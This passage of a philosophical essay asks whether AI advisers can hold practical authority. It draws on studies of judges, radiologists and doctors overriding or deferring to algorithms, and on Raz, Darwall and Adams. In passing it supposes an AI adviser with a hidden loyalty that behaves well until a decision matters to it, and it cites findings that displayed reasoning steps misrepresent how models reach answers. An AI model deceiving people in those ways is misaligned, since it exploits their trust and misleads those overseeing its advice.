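In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended, then recommended release or detention. The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

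A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if she is no better at predicting it. To avoid mistaking leniency for a lack of skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants, starting with those it scored as least risky.

A second difficulty was that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges therefore gives some indication of how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

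On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Angelova and colleagues allowed for luck in each judge's results, so the judges who beat the algorithm probably did so through skill.

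Studies in other fields found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation system ended up with worse hires, and that many doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

On Raz's test, the bail algorithm would have no authority over the skilled judges on these decisions, because they would do worse by following it every time. It could still pass the test for most of their colleagues, who hold the same job and read the same reports. A judge would have trouble telling which group she was in, because the skilled judges resembled the rest in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

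### Why some overrides help

The skilled judges seem to have differed from the others in their use of private information, meaning facts that a judge had but the algorithm did not use. They overrode the algorithm no less often than the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a new algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the information that the original algorithm used. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm trained to imitate them, so they were probably adding something useful. The other judges did worse than the one that imitated them. They would have made better decisions if they had consistently applied their usual approach to the information the original algorithm used and ignored everything else.

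The unskilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to more useful warning signs. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These explanations are more tentative than the finding that the judges differed in skill, but they are similar to a finding from research on forecasting, that the best forecasters are better at separating useful signals from noise.

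A minister could make the same mistakes. If a newspaper reported a death on a crowded southern ward, she might send more beds south, even though a single death is weak evidence of where patients need them most. She would do better to ask why the ward was crowded and whether the adviser knew.

The best overrides may be ones whose reasons are easy to state and check. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a study in which nine primary care doctors reviewed AI recommendations. One doctor rejected advice to start a patient on a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it. The AI's error resembles what Raz calls a clear mistake, because the doctor could see it without reworking the whole case. But the doctors improved mostly by adding the system's suggestions to their own plans.

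Weak advice doesn't by itself justify an override. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did worse on complex cases. Doctors often managed those cases poorly too, so a doctor who knew about the model's weakness would still need to know whether her own judgment was better.

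#### Feedback

People can learn when to override only if they find out who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants received the correct answers as they went along in only 10. In a typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice, so they had little chance to learn how good they or the system were.

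Feedback seemed to matter most when the system explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, people using AI did worse by 0.31 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though this is based on only 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

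If Berger and colleagues are right, the averages in the meta-analyses understate how well experienced people could do. But many officials get poor feedback. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have come back to court, and the minister gets clear feedback on flu forecasts but not on allocations. Her years in the job may therefore make her more confident about allocations without improving her overrides.

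Dividing the work with the adviser might also let the minister avoid choosing case by case. She could leave the forecast to the adviser and decide for herself how to weigh long journeys for frail patients. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of the task. This finding is also only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis had just three experiments in which the researchers fixed the division in advance.

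### Following wrong advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of following advice they should have rejected. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt her to.

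*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on errors of commission by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

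The least experienced of these radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and also departed from about a fifth of the right ones. If these rates held across the last 40 mammograms, they rated about 62 percent correctly, but would have reached 70 percent by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group reached about 71 percent, barely better than copying. More scepticism alone would not have fixed this, because the radiologists needed to direct it at the wrong suggestions.

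Bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This is a problem for deferring to a very capable adviser, whose reasoning may be the hardest to check.

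Even a small tendency to follow wrong advice can cancel a large benefit. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measures how often doctors correct a wrong diagnosis after seeing AI advice, and how often they abandon a correct one. Suppose a doctor is right in 90 of 100 cases before seeing the advice. If the advice leads her to correct half of her 10 mistakes but abandon a tenth of her 90 correct diagnoses, she gains 5 right answers and loses 9. In the study, the doctors sometimes gave up correct diagnoses, but accuracy improved substantially overall.

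Errors of omission may be harder to notice than bad recommendations, because a doctor reading a sensible list must think of the missing item herself. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions. The worst system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in nearly a quarter of cases if a doctor had followed them without adding anything. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, however, so even the worst system was better than no care.

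One real-world trial found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A computer classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But they may have paid it little attention or already agreed with it, so the trial doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

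### What makes advice look more authoritative than it is

In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, a run the researchers had arranged. A system that is right 70 percent of the time would produce such a run only about once in 35 attempts, so the radiologists were reasonably impressed, though the arrangement made the run misleading.

Explanations can also mislead. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. Many AI systems now display a chain of thought, written steps that look like the reasoning behind an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which these steps did not reflect how the model reached its answer.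 It argues that the steps make a system seem like a person thinking through a problem, and so easier to treat as an expert. It also warns that people who see a system do well on a narrow task may assume it is good at much else.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. That may go too far, since their paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. The findings on feedback suggest a compromise in which people see explanations and regularly learn whether the advice was right.

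People may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect less of the blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If the minister thinks the newspapers will blame the adviser, she too has a reason to sign, whether or not the advice is accurate.

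### How far do these results carry over?

Most of the experiments used narrow tasks whose answers the researchers could check. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of AI help with diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. A written case leaves out much of what a doctor would learn by talking to a patient, so these trials may understate how often private information justifies an override. The trials also end too soon to show whether people who rely on AI lose their skills. The bail judges made real decisions, but usually from a short report before the hearing began.

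The studies also measure accuracy better than they measure whether decisions are good. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that another bail algorithm's recommendations might be needlessly harsh unless new crimes are treated as very harmful. A judge who overrides such a recommendation may agree with the algorithm about the risk but care more about keeping people out of jail. Similarly, Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a better measure of diagnoses than of treatment recommendations.

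Also, none of these people were overriding a system far more capable than they were. The bail algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and the skilled judges beat it partly by using facts it didn't use. The same judges might do harm by overriding a far more capable adviser. Overriding it could still help if they had information it lacked, but such an adviser might also be better at asking them for the missing facts.

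Tests like these would have trouble measuring such an adviser. Wu and colleagues scored plans against specialists' ratings, and Everett and colleagues had doctors do the grading. If a system's recommendation were better than the specialists' own, it could be marked as a mistake, and a doctor could gain points for rejecting it. Outcomes such as survival or a defendant's return to court avoid this problem, but they take longer to collect and depend on many things besides the decision.

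The experiments also don't test an adviser with a hidden loyalty. Dratsch and colleagues came closest, because their radiologists saw a run of good suggestions before the bad ones began, much as a disloyal adviser might behave well until a decision mattered to it. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They could check each suggestion against the image, but the minister often has no comparable way to check a recommendation before she signs it.

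## Does the benefit of following advice create a duty to follow it?

Many of the people in these experiments would have got better results by always following the advice they received, but that doesn't settle whether they had a duty to follow it. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) describes an example from the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall that separates the two questions, along with Raz's answer to it.

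Darwall imagines that he could put his retirement savings in the hands of a financial expert. He has good reasons to provide for his old age, apart from any duty to support himself or anyone else. He would act on those reasons better by treating the expert's instructions as orders than by weighing them as advice, even allowing for the value of making his own choices. The expert therefore seems to pass Raz's main test, the normal justification thesis. But if Darwall ignored her and spent the money on a boat, he would be foolish and might later regret it, yet she would have little ground to complain that he had disobeyed her, because he never owed her obedience.

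Raz's reply to Darwall does not treat the expert as an exception, though he could have, since he calls his test the normal way to show that someone has authority. Financial advisers are too ordinary to count as exceptions, and if Raz excluded them, it would be hard to see why he should include the health minister's AI adviser, which does much the same job.

### Authority as a right to demand

Darwall thinks the expert lacks the standing to demand anything of her client. If you are standing on a woman's foot, she can demand that you move, and you must answer to her if you refuse. Bystanders, as members of the same moral community, can also demand that you move and can blame you if you don't. On Darwall's view, anyone with practical authority can make valid demands, and the people who receive those demands are accountable for meeting them. Star and Delmas explain that he thinks authority, valid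 demands and accountability are defined in terms of one another, so other kinds of facts, such as who knows more about pensions, can never establish that one person has authority over another.

Darwall makes the same point about an alarm clock with a recorded voice that tells its owner, "You must get out of bed now!" He thinks it would make no difference if the owner hired a person to stand beside the bed and give the order.

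Raz replied in 2010 that he and Darwall are explaining different things. Darwall asks who may demand that people perform duties they already have, or seek compensation when they don't. Raz wants to explain the power to impose new duties, which governments claim over citizens and parents over children. These are distinct, because the minister can give a hospital manager a duty to open a ward even if it is someone else's job to discipline him for keeping it closed. But Raz also holds that exercising authority means appealing to a duty to obey, and he needs to explain what makes this a duty and not just a very good reason. Part of the difference seems to be that others may blame someone who neglects a duty. The quality of the expert's instructions does not explain why anyone could blame her client for ignoring them.

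Star and Delmas defend Raz by arguing that someone can have authority over us even if we would not deserve blame for disobeying. If a man hires a life coach who orders him to get up at seven, and he stays in bed, they would call him imprudent but not blame him. They still think the coach has practical authority over him, and they suggest that even a reliable alarm clock might. They suspect that people resist this conclusion because we so rarely know what is best for another adult. So they ask us to imagine a teacher who knows exactly what is best for her student, and a student who has good grounds to believe this. In that case, they say, he really ought to follow her.

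He would be making a mistake if he didn't. But in this broader sense of "authority", the minister's adviser could have authority over her even if she had no duty that people could blame her for neglecting. The broader sense therefore doesn't support the claim that the benefit of following advice creates a duty to follow it.

Star and Delmas also compare a coach you have hired with a stranger who has secretly gathered accurate information about you and then gives you a life-changing instruction. Most people would deny that the stranger has authority over you. Darwall could explain the difference by pointing to your agreement with the coach. Star and Delmas reply that Raz can explain it equally well, because you have grounds to trust the coach but not the stranger.

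We can separate these explanations by giving the stranger a track record. Suppose he has written to you for ten years, you have checked every letter, and he has always been right. You now have better grounds to trust him than most people have to trust a coach, and it would be rash to ignore his next letter. But you still seem to have no duty to follow it. The minister is in a similar position if she has seen ten years of good recommendations but has never promised to adopt them.

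### A reason of the wrong kind

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz's test offers the "wrong kind" of reason for thinking that someone has authority. If a client would benefit from treating an expert as an authority, the client has a reason to do so, but this does not show that the expert is one. Similarly, if someone offered you a million pounds to believe that the Earth is flat, you would have a good reason to want that belief but no evidence that it was true. Darwall makes the same criticism of John Stuart Mill's defence of rights. Even if society would be happier if it protected certain rights, he thinks, this would not show that people have them.

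The objection succeeds if Raz infers that directives are binding from the fact that people have reason to treat them as binding. But he can deny making this inference and say that the benefit itself makes the directives binding, just as drivers' need to avoid collisions explains why they have a duty to keep to the side of the road that the government chose. Whether he is right then depends on whether benefit creates duties in particular cases, and in the case of the financial expert it apparently doesn't.

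The political philosopher Thomas Christiano offers the case of George, who works in a Nazi factory. We can fill in the case by supposing that the overseer shoots workers who disobey. George could judge for himself which orders he can safely ignore, but he would often judge wrongly, and his small acts of defiance would not slow the factory down. So even counting his reasons not to help the regime, he does better if he treats every order as binding. Yet nobody would conclude that the overseer has legitimate authority over him.

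Raz could point out that the dependence thesis requires authorities to base their orders on their subjects' reasons, and the overseer does not base his on George's. But Raz uses that thesis to judge how well authorities do their job, and he accepts that legitimate authorities sometimes do it badly. He could also say that George has reason to obey only because of the gun. But Raz thinks a government can rarely be legitimate unless people generally follow it, and governments achieve this partly by threatening those who don't. He would need to explain why force can help give a decent government authority but cannot do the same for the overseer. The obvious explanation is that the overseer has no right to run the factory or threaten anyone in it, and Raz's test does not measure that kind of standing.

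Hershovitz (2010), in *The Role of Authority*, looks for that standing in social practices. He argues that being able to perform the function of an authority is not enough to make someone an authority. Chefs, teachers and parents have authority as part of their roles, and justifying that authority requires justifying the practices those roles belong to. A brilliant cook who walked in from the street would have no authority to give orders in a restaurant kitchen, even if following them would make the food better.

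This seems right about the cook, and it helps explain the case of the financial expert. In financial advice, clients keep the decision, and there are good reasons for a practice like that. The same is true of the minister and her adviser. But Hershovitz's approach leaves open what justifies a practice. If a practice is justified because it helps people act better on their reasons, then benefit matters after all, though it justifies a system of roles and does not give each good adviser authority over the people they advise.

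### What changes once the expert has spoken

Raz agrees with Darwall that the financial expert has no practical authority over her client, and tries to explain this with his own theory. According to McBride, Raz says she has theoretical authority, so the client should believe that if he is going to invest in a pension fund, he should choose the one she names. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does which fund he should choose. He can do as well by acting on his own beliefs as by obeying her, so she doesn't satisfy the normal justification thesis.

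McBride draws two principles from this reply. First, an expert fails Raz's test on a particular matter if, once she has given her instruction, she and the person she instructs know equally well what he should do. Second, she can have authority only if he is able to know that she knows better, and being able to know this also entitles him to believe her.

The reply also applies to AI. Suppose the adviser recommends sending forty beds north. The minister has good grounds to trust it, so she comes to believe that the beds should go north, and an order would add nothing. If Raz is right about the financial expert, he must also accept that any AI system whose only advantage is that it knows more gives us only reasons for belief, however accurate its recommendations become.

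It is less clear that Raz can consistently give this reply. He says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, which suggests that the rest of us are, because the government knows more than we do. But once the government has told us that a drug is dangerous, we can believe that too. By the same reasoning, it would then lose its authority over us on that subject.

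Raz can partly answer this objection, because he treats instructions differently when they coordinate people or set a precise limit where reasons leave it vague. No particular speed is the right limit for a road until someone sets one, so a driver could not have learned it from an expert beforehand. But an expert can know that a drug is poisonous before any government warns against it. Raz would therefore have to accept that governments have less authority over matters like drug safety than they claim. This may not trouble him, since he already thinks that states in general have less authority than they claim.

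Temptation is another difficulty. The client may believe everything the expert tells him and still want the boat. He knows what he should do as well as she does, but he would be more likely to do it if he treated her instruction as final. The minister may believe that the north needs the beds and still be tempted to send them to a marginal constituency in the south. Raz thinks an authority can help by protecting people from temptation, so his reply to Darwall doesn't explain why the expert lacks authority here. The client does need some way to stop reopening the question. But he could get the same benefit by making a firm resolution, which would have no right to his obedience.

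A client who refuses to believe the expert raises a further problem. He doesn't share her knowledge, so on McBride's reading Raz's reply does not apply to him, and it would be odd if his stubbornness gave her an authority that she lacks over clients who trust her. Raz could avoid this by comparing obedience with what the client would achieve if he gave her opinion the weight it deserves. But most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm gave its recommendations less weight than they deserved, and would have done better by obeying. The algorithm passes Raz's test for those judges if the test concerns how people actually behave, but probably fails if it concerns how they would behave if they responded properly to evidence. Raz's reply to Darwall needs the second version of the test, while his argument from track records is most persuasive on the first, because real people give their own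 opinions too much weight.

### What kind of reason does AI advice give?

In Enoch's terms, AI advice usually reveals a reason that someone already had, but it can also trigger one by changing the facts. Suppose the adviser recommends sending beds north, the recommendation leaks, and hospitals there hire nurses because they expect the extra beds. The minister now has a further reason to send the beds, since otherwise the nurses would have no wards to work on. Or suppose she has promised parliament to publish an explanation whenever she departs from the adviser. A recommendation she rejects then triggers a duty to publish. The adviser needs no authority in either case. A false rumour about beds could have led the hospitals to hire the nurses, and the duty to publish comes from her promise. George's overseer also triggers a reason, because his threat makes obedience a means of staying alive.

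A tie between options shows whether the adviser also creates reasons, as an order does. Suppose the adviser reports that the two allocations are equally good in every way that matters, the minister agrees, and the adviser then picks the north. An order from parliament to choose the north would give her a duty to do so, but the adviser's choice does not, and nobody would have grounds to object if she tossed a coin. Similarly, if two pension funds are equally good and the expert tells her client to take one, he neither breaches a duty nor acts foolishly by taking the other.

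The test gives the same result for a much better adviser. An AI system that never made a mistake would show the minister exactly what reasons she had, and she would be fully justified in believing it. But if those reasons did not settle what she should do, its recommendation would not give her a further reason.

### Should an authority be trustworthy and responsible?

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...*, argues that Raz's test fails both as a reason for one person to accept another's authority and as an account of when a state is morally legitimate. David Estlund similarly objects to treating experts as bosses. An example in Adams's *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* shows the appeal of this view. When strangers tell a smoker to stop smoking, he will naturally ask who they think they are, even if they are right about his lungs. Adams also points out that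 an interior designer needs your permission to enter your home, even if it would be desirable to let her in.

Adams does not abandon Raz's test. He adds further conditions to it, because he thinks that a command, unlike advice, demands that someone else put herself in the speaker's hands. Suppose you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, and you find some badly injured, unconscious hikers. Adams thinks your friend has authority over you for as long as the emergency lasts, for four reasons:

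1. You already have a duty to help the hikers, and it is important enough to limit your right to decide for yourself.
2. You are more likely to fulfil this duty by following your friend than by following your own judgment. This is essentially Raz's test.
3. Your friend understands what it means to command you and accepts responsibility for it.
4. She is trustworthy, which means she is competent and committed to the right reasons.

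If your friend mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, she would fail the fourth condition, and you should check her instructions against your own judgment even though she is the better doctor. The first condition excludes financial experts, personal trainers and cooking teachers, since you usually have no duty to save, exercise or cook well. They can meet it if you create a duty by consenting to obey them. Adams thinks Raz's theory has trouble here because people have reasons for nearly everything they do, so anyone who could help them act on those reasons is a candidate for authority. He lists reliable computers among the candidates that worry critics.

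The minister has a serious duty to her patients, and the adviser may well forecast flu better than she does. But it would still fail Adams's third condition unless it could understand and accept responsibility for what she does at its direction, and a hidden loyalty would make it fail the fourth. Adams thinks institutions can meet these conditions through their rules and accountability, without relying on any official's good character. So a public agency that ran the adviser, published its errors and answered to parliament might meet them even if the software did not, and the authority would then belong to the agency.

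These extra conditions may not matter much in practice. Suppose that instead of your doctor friend you have a medical app that is just as reliable and works without a signal. It tells you to press on a hiker's wound. You would do wrong to ignore it and try a remedy of your own, even though the app accepts no responsibility. The hiker would have the same complaint against you as if you had ignored the doctor. Your duty to press on the wound is a duty to the hiker, and it holds whether the best available instructions come from a person or an app.

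The doctor's authority makes more difference when you have to lift the hiker together. If she says "lift on three", you should lift on three because she chose it, even though lifting on two would have worked just as well. Her authority also affects who is responsible for the result. Like Owens, Adams thinks that people who command others become responsible for what those others do, although he adds that this need not make the others any less responsible.

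### Whom does an override wrong?

These cases suggest a way to settle the dispute between Raz and his critics. Ignoring advice is at most foolish when the reasons behind it are a person's own interests, as with the financial expert's client, who harms only himself. But if those reasons are duties to other people, ignoring the advice may wrong them, as when a doctor ignores a reliable diagnosis because she dislikes being corrected. Neither the client nor the doctor wrongs the adviser.

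Whether someone has a duty to follow advice depends on their reasons for following it, not on the kind of adviser. Darwall stipulates that his client's reasons for saving have nothing to do with supporting anyone else. If the client has a disabled son who will depend on the pension, spending it on a boat may wrong the son. The minister may wrong no one by ignoring the adviser's warning about her own blood pressure, but may wrong patients by ignoring its forecast for the northern hospitals.

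Whether the minister wrongs her patients by overriding the adviser depends on the grounds she had at the time, not on how the override turns out. Suppose she is right in only about one in six of her disagreements with the adviser. If she overrides it on a hunch, she exposes patients to worse odds without good reason. She seems to wrong them even when the hunch is correct, much as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he endangered. But if she overrides it because a burst pipe has closed a ward that the advice assumes is open, she does nothing wrong, even if a second pipe bursts and her plan fails. She can also wrong patients by following the adviser, for example by signing a recommendation that she could easily have seen rested on last year's figures.

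Some philosophers would say that this proposal proves less than it appears to, because a directive can bind you without your owing anything to the person who issued it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Enoch and Raz among those who focus on the power to impose duties rather than on a right to be obeyed. Adams also treats authority as a power and denies that deference must be owed to the authority. A soldier who deserts his post may wrong his comrades and his country without wronging the officer who put him there. So the adviser could have authority over the minister even though she cannot wrong it. The example of the two equally good allocations is better evidence that it lacks authority, because it shows that the adviser cannot give her a new duty.

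Whether the minister owes her duty to the patients or to the software affects what the duty requires, even if she would usually wrong her patients by overriding the adviser and so must follow it nearly every time. If she owes the duty to the patients, it lapses as soon as she discovers that the recommendation rests on an error, and she doesn't need the adviser's permission to depart from it. Patients can also release people from duties that exist for their benefit. A man who wants treatment close to his family can ask his doctor to ignore the adviser's choice of a better hospital far away, and the doctor does not wrong him by agreeing.

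The objection is partly right. As the adviser improves, the minister will less and less often have good grounds to override it. She might reach a point where every override she is tempted to make would wrong somebody, except in the cases that Raz's independence condition reserves for people to decide themselves. She would then have very little discretion, even though the adviser had no authority over her.

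### What does the law require of doctors?

Courts have to decide when a doctor breaches her duty to a patient by ignoring a more accurate system. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once machines were demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law would require doctors to use them in some fields. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law statistical superiority alone does not create such a duty. Berz writes about systems that find patterns in medical data, such as scans, and excludes chatbots.

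Since *Bolam* (1957), English courts have decided whether a doctor was negligent by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. So a doctor may have acted reasonably even if she rejected a correct recommendation or accepted an incorrect one.

Berz thinks a doctor could have a duty to follow an AI system's advice, but only if regulators have approved the system, it suits the patient, and an institution such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments for the National Health Service, has endorsed it. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made the recommendation. Even then, she could depart from the advice if she explained why, for example because the system was not designed for patients like hers or because the patient had made an informed refusal.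 Unease alone would not be enough. Blind reliance can also be negligent, for instance if the advice contradicts the other evidence and the doctor does no further tests.

This fits the proposal that an override can wrong the patient without wronging the adviser. The doctor has to justify herself because of what she owes the patient, who can decline the treatment. English law requires doctors to disclose significant risks so that patients can decide for themselves, and it lets them decide foolishly, a freedom doctors don't have when deciding on a patient's behalf.

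Berz offers two arguments against relying on averages. First, a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. Raz's theory implies the same about authority. Second, a better average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients with a certain cancer belong to a group that is rare in the system's training data. A doctor misses 9 of the 90 cancers in the majority and 1 of the 10 in the minority. The system misses 1 in the majority and 4 in the minority. If the doctor always follows the system, she will miss 5 cancers instead of 10, but patients in the minority will be four times as likely to go undiagnosed. She would do best to follow the system for the majority and her own judgment for the minority, missing only 2.

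In this example, a patient in the minority could complain if the doctor followed the system. But the doctor can answer this objection with better statistics, since a breakdown by group would show her when to override the system. If the system were more accurate than she is for every group she treats, the argument about minorities would no longer count against following it.

Berz's requirement that doctors be able to interpret each recommendation is harder to defend. One argument for it is that nobody can reasonably expect a doctor to defer to a recommendation she cannot question. But Berz notes that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the trial details, because they can rely on the standards those drugs had to meet. Berz adds that AI systems do not yet have comparable standards. If they did, the case for requiring an explanation each time would be weaker. A doctor might then reject an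 accurate but unexplained recommendation, escape liability under Berz's conditions, and still have wronged a patient who would have been better off had the doctor followed it.

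## Which decisions should people make themselves, even if they make them worse?

English law lets a patient refuse treatment that would do her good, and few people want to change that. Raz's independence condition can accommodate this because it leaves people to decide for themselves where that matters more than deciding correctly, as in the matchmaker's case. The more decisions are like marriage in this respect, the less of life a superior AI adviser could have authority over.

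### Is there a criterion?

Raz gives this comparison and some examples, but no general account of what makes deciding for oneself matter more than deciding well. He admits that his theory relies on very few ideas and "may well appear to be too thin", and this is one place where it is. Anyone applying the condition has to look at why people want to make particular choices themselves.

Suppose a man needs a birthday present for his mother. An AI adviser that had read her messages might find something she would enjoy more than anything he would think of. But part of what she values in a present is that her son thought about her, and that would be lost if the adviser chose it for him. He could still ask which pottery classes near her have free places, or hear a suggestion and see for himself why it would suit her, because the adviser's judgment would not be replacing his.

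Friendship is similar. Many friendships began because a host seated two people together, and an adviser that predicted who would get on could also bring friends together. But someone who kept seeing a person only because his adviser told him to would be a poor friend, even if the prediction was accurate.

Choosing a career is a mixed case. Many people want to shape their own lives, and their work is a large part of that. But they also have reasons to pay the rent and do work they are good at, and those reasons apply whoever makes the choice. In several countries a central scheme assigns new doctors to hospitals. A doctor who accepts her assignment gives up much less control over her life than she would if the scheme had also chosen medicine for her.

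A directive to adopt a religion would fail for another reason. Someone who recites a creed because an adviser has calculated that it will make her happier does not yet believe it. Many believers want an authority on prayer or diet, and Zagzebski defends their reliance on one. So the independence condition protects the choice of a faith much more than the decisions people make within it.

People often say that a patient should choose her own medical treatment because only she knows how much a limp or a lost year of work would matter to her. This argument is about accuracy, so it gives her no reason to decide for herself if an adviser could learn what she cares about and use that knowledge better than she can.

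These cases suggest a test, which is to ask what would be lost if the adviser picked exactly the option the person would have picked. The son's gift would lose something, but a pension fund would lose nothing. The test separates the value of choosing from the value of choosing well, but it does not measure how much choosing matters, and people will disagree about the answers. Many couples whose parents arranged their marriages would say they lost nothing by it, so even the matchmaker case may fall outside the condition for some people.

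### Does the condition weaken as the adviser improves?

Some reasons for people to make their own decisions weaken when they have better advisers. A better adviser would know more about a patient's tastes and fears, so the patient's special knowledge of herself would count for less. People also learn to choose by choosing, and a teenager who picks bad friends may become a better judge of character. That reason weakens too if good advice is always available, though a person who cannot judge character will also be worse at judging whose advice to trust.

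When choosing for oneself is part of what makes a result valuable, a better adviser doesn't reduce the value of choosing, but its advice may improve the result enough to outweigh that value. Suppose we score careers from 0 to 100 by how well they would go, whoever chose them, and add 20 points if the person chose for herself. If her own choice scores 70, or 90 with the bonus, an adviser should replace her judgment if its pick scores 95, but not if it scores 80. With the birthday present, the son's own choice might score 90 before the bonus. Even a perfect adviser could then add only 10 points, which is less than the bonus, so no improvement would be enough.

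Nobody can really measure these quantities, and Placani doubts that people can always compare them. The bonus for deciding for oneself may also grow with the stakes. Most people care far more about choosing their own spouse than choosing their own clothes, so a weightier decision isn't automatically a better candidate for deference.

### A small risk and a grave one

The minister's own health shows what happens when only the harm from choosing badly changes. Suppose her AI adviser recommends a daily tablet. Out of 100 women like her, 5 will have a stroke in the next ten years without it and 4 with it, but it makes nearly everyone who takes it tired. She would rather be alert, so she refuses it. Even if the adviser is right that most women who refuse the tablet come to regret it, the decision is hers, and the small harm from a mistake does not outweigh the value of running her own life.

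Now suppose the adviser finds a weak artery that is likely to burst. Without an operation she has a 50 percent chance of dying within a year, and with it a 5 percent chance. She refuses because she hates hospitals. It is hard to believe that deciding for herself is worth adding 45 percentage points to her risk of dying within a year. Death would also end all her later choices, so even someone who cared only about directing her own life would have a strong reason to accept the operation.

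On Raz's comparison, the independence condition stops protecting her refusal at some point between the tablet and the artery. If a surgeon with the power to issue directives passed Raz's other tests, she would have a duty to obey him and have the operation. Many people would reject that conclusion, and one way to avoid it is to treat control over one's own body as a right that does not weaken as the stakes rise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that people have a much broader right not to have duties imposed on them without their consent. That right would rule out Raz's theory altogether, but a right over one's own body would not.

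Raz's defenders can also point out that a duty to obey the surgeon would not entitle him to operate by force, since authority and the right to coerce are separate. That explains why the law should let her refuse, but it still leaves her with a duty to obey. Darwall's example of the financial client suggests that she has no such duty. Refusing the operation is a terrible mistake, because staying alive is worth more than making the choice herself, and her friends should try hard to talk her out of it. But if nobody depends on her, she wrongs no one by refusing, and she is still entitled to choose.

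When a patient refuses a blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it, the adviser's survival figures do not bear on her reason. To follow all her reasons better than she does, the adviser would have to be a better judge of what God requires, and nobody can check its record on that.

A better adviser can also turn the small case into the grave one. The tablet prevents one stroke among 100 women, and today nobody can say whose. An adviser that could identify that woman would tell her that she will have a stroke unless she takes the tablet, and tell the other 99 that it would only make them tired. Deciding for herself is as valuable to her as before, but a bad decision now means a certain stroke instead of a 1 percent risk of one.

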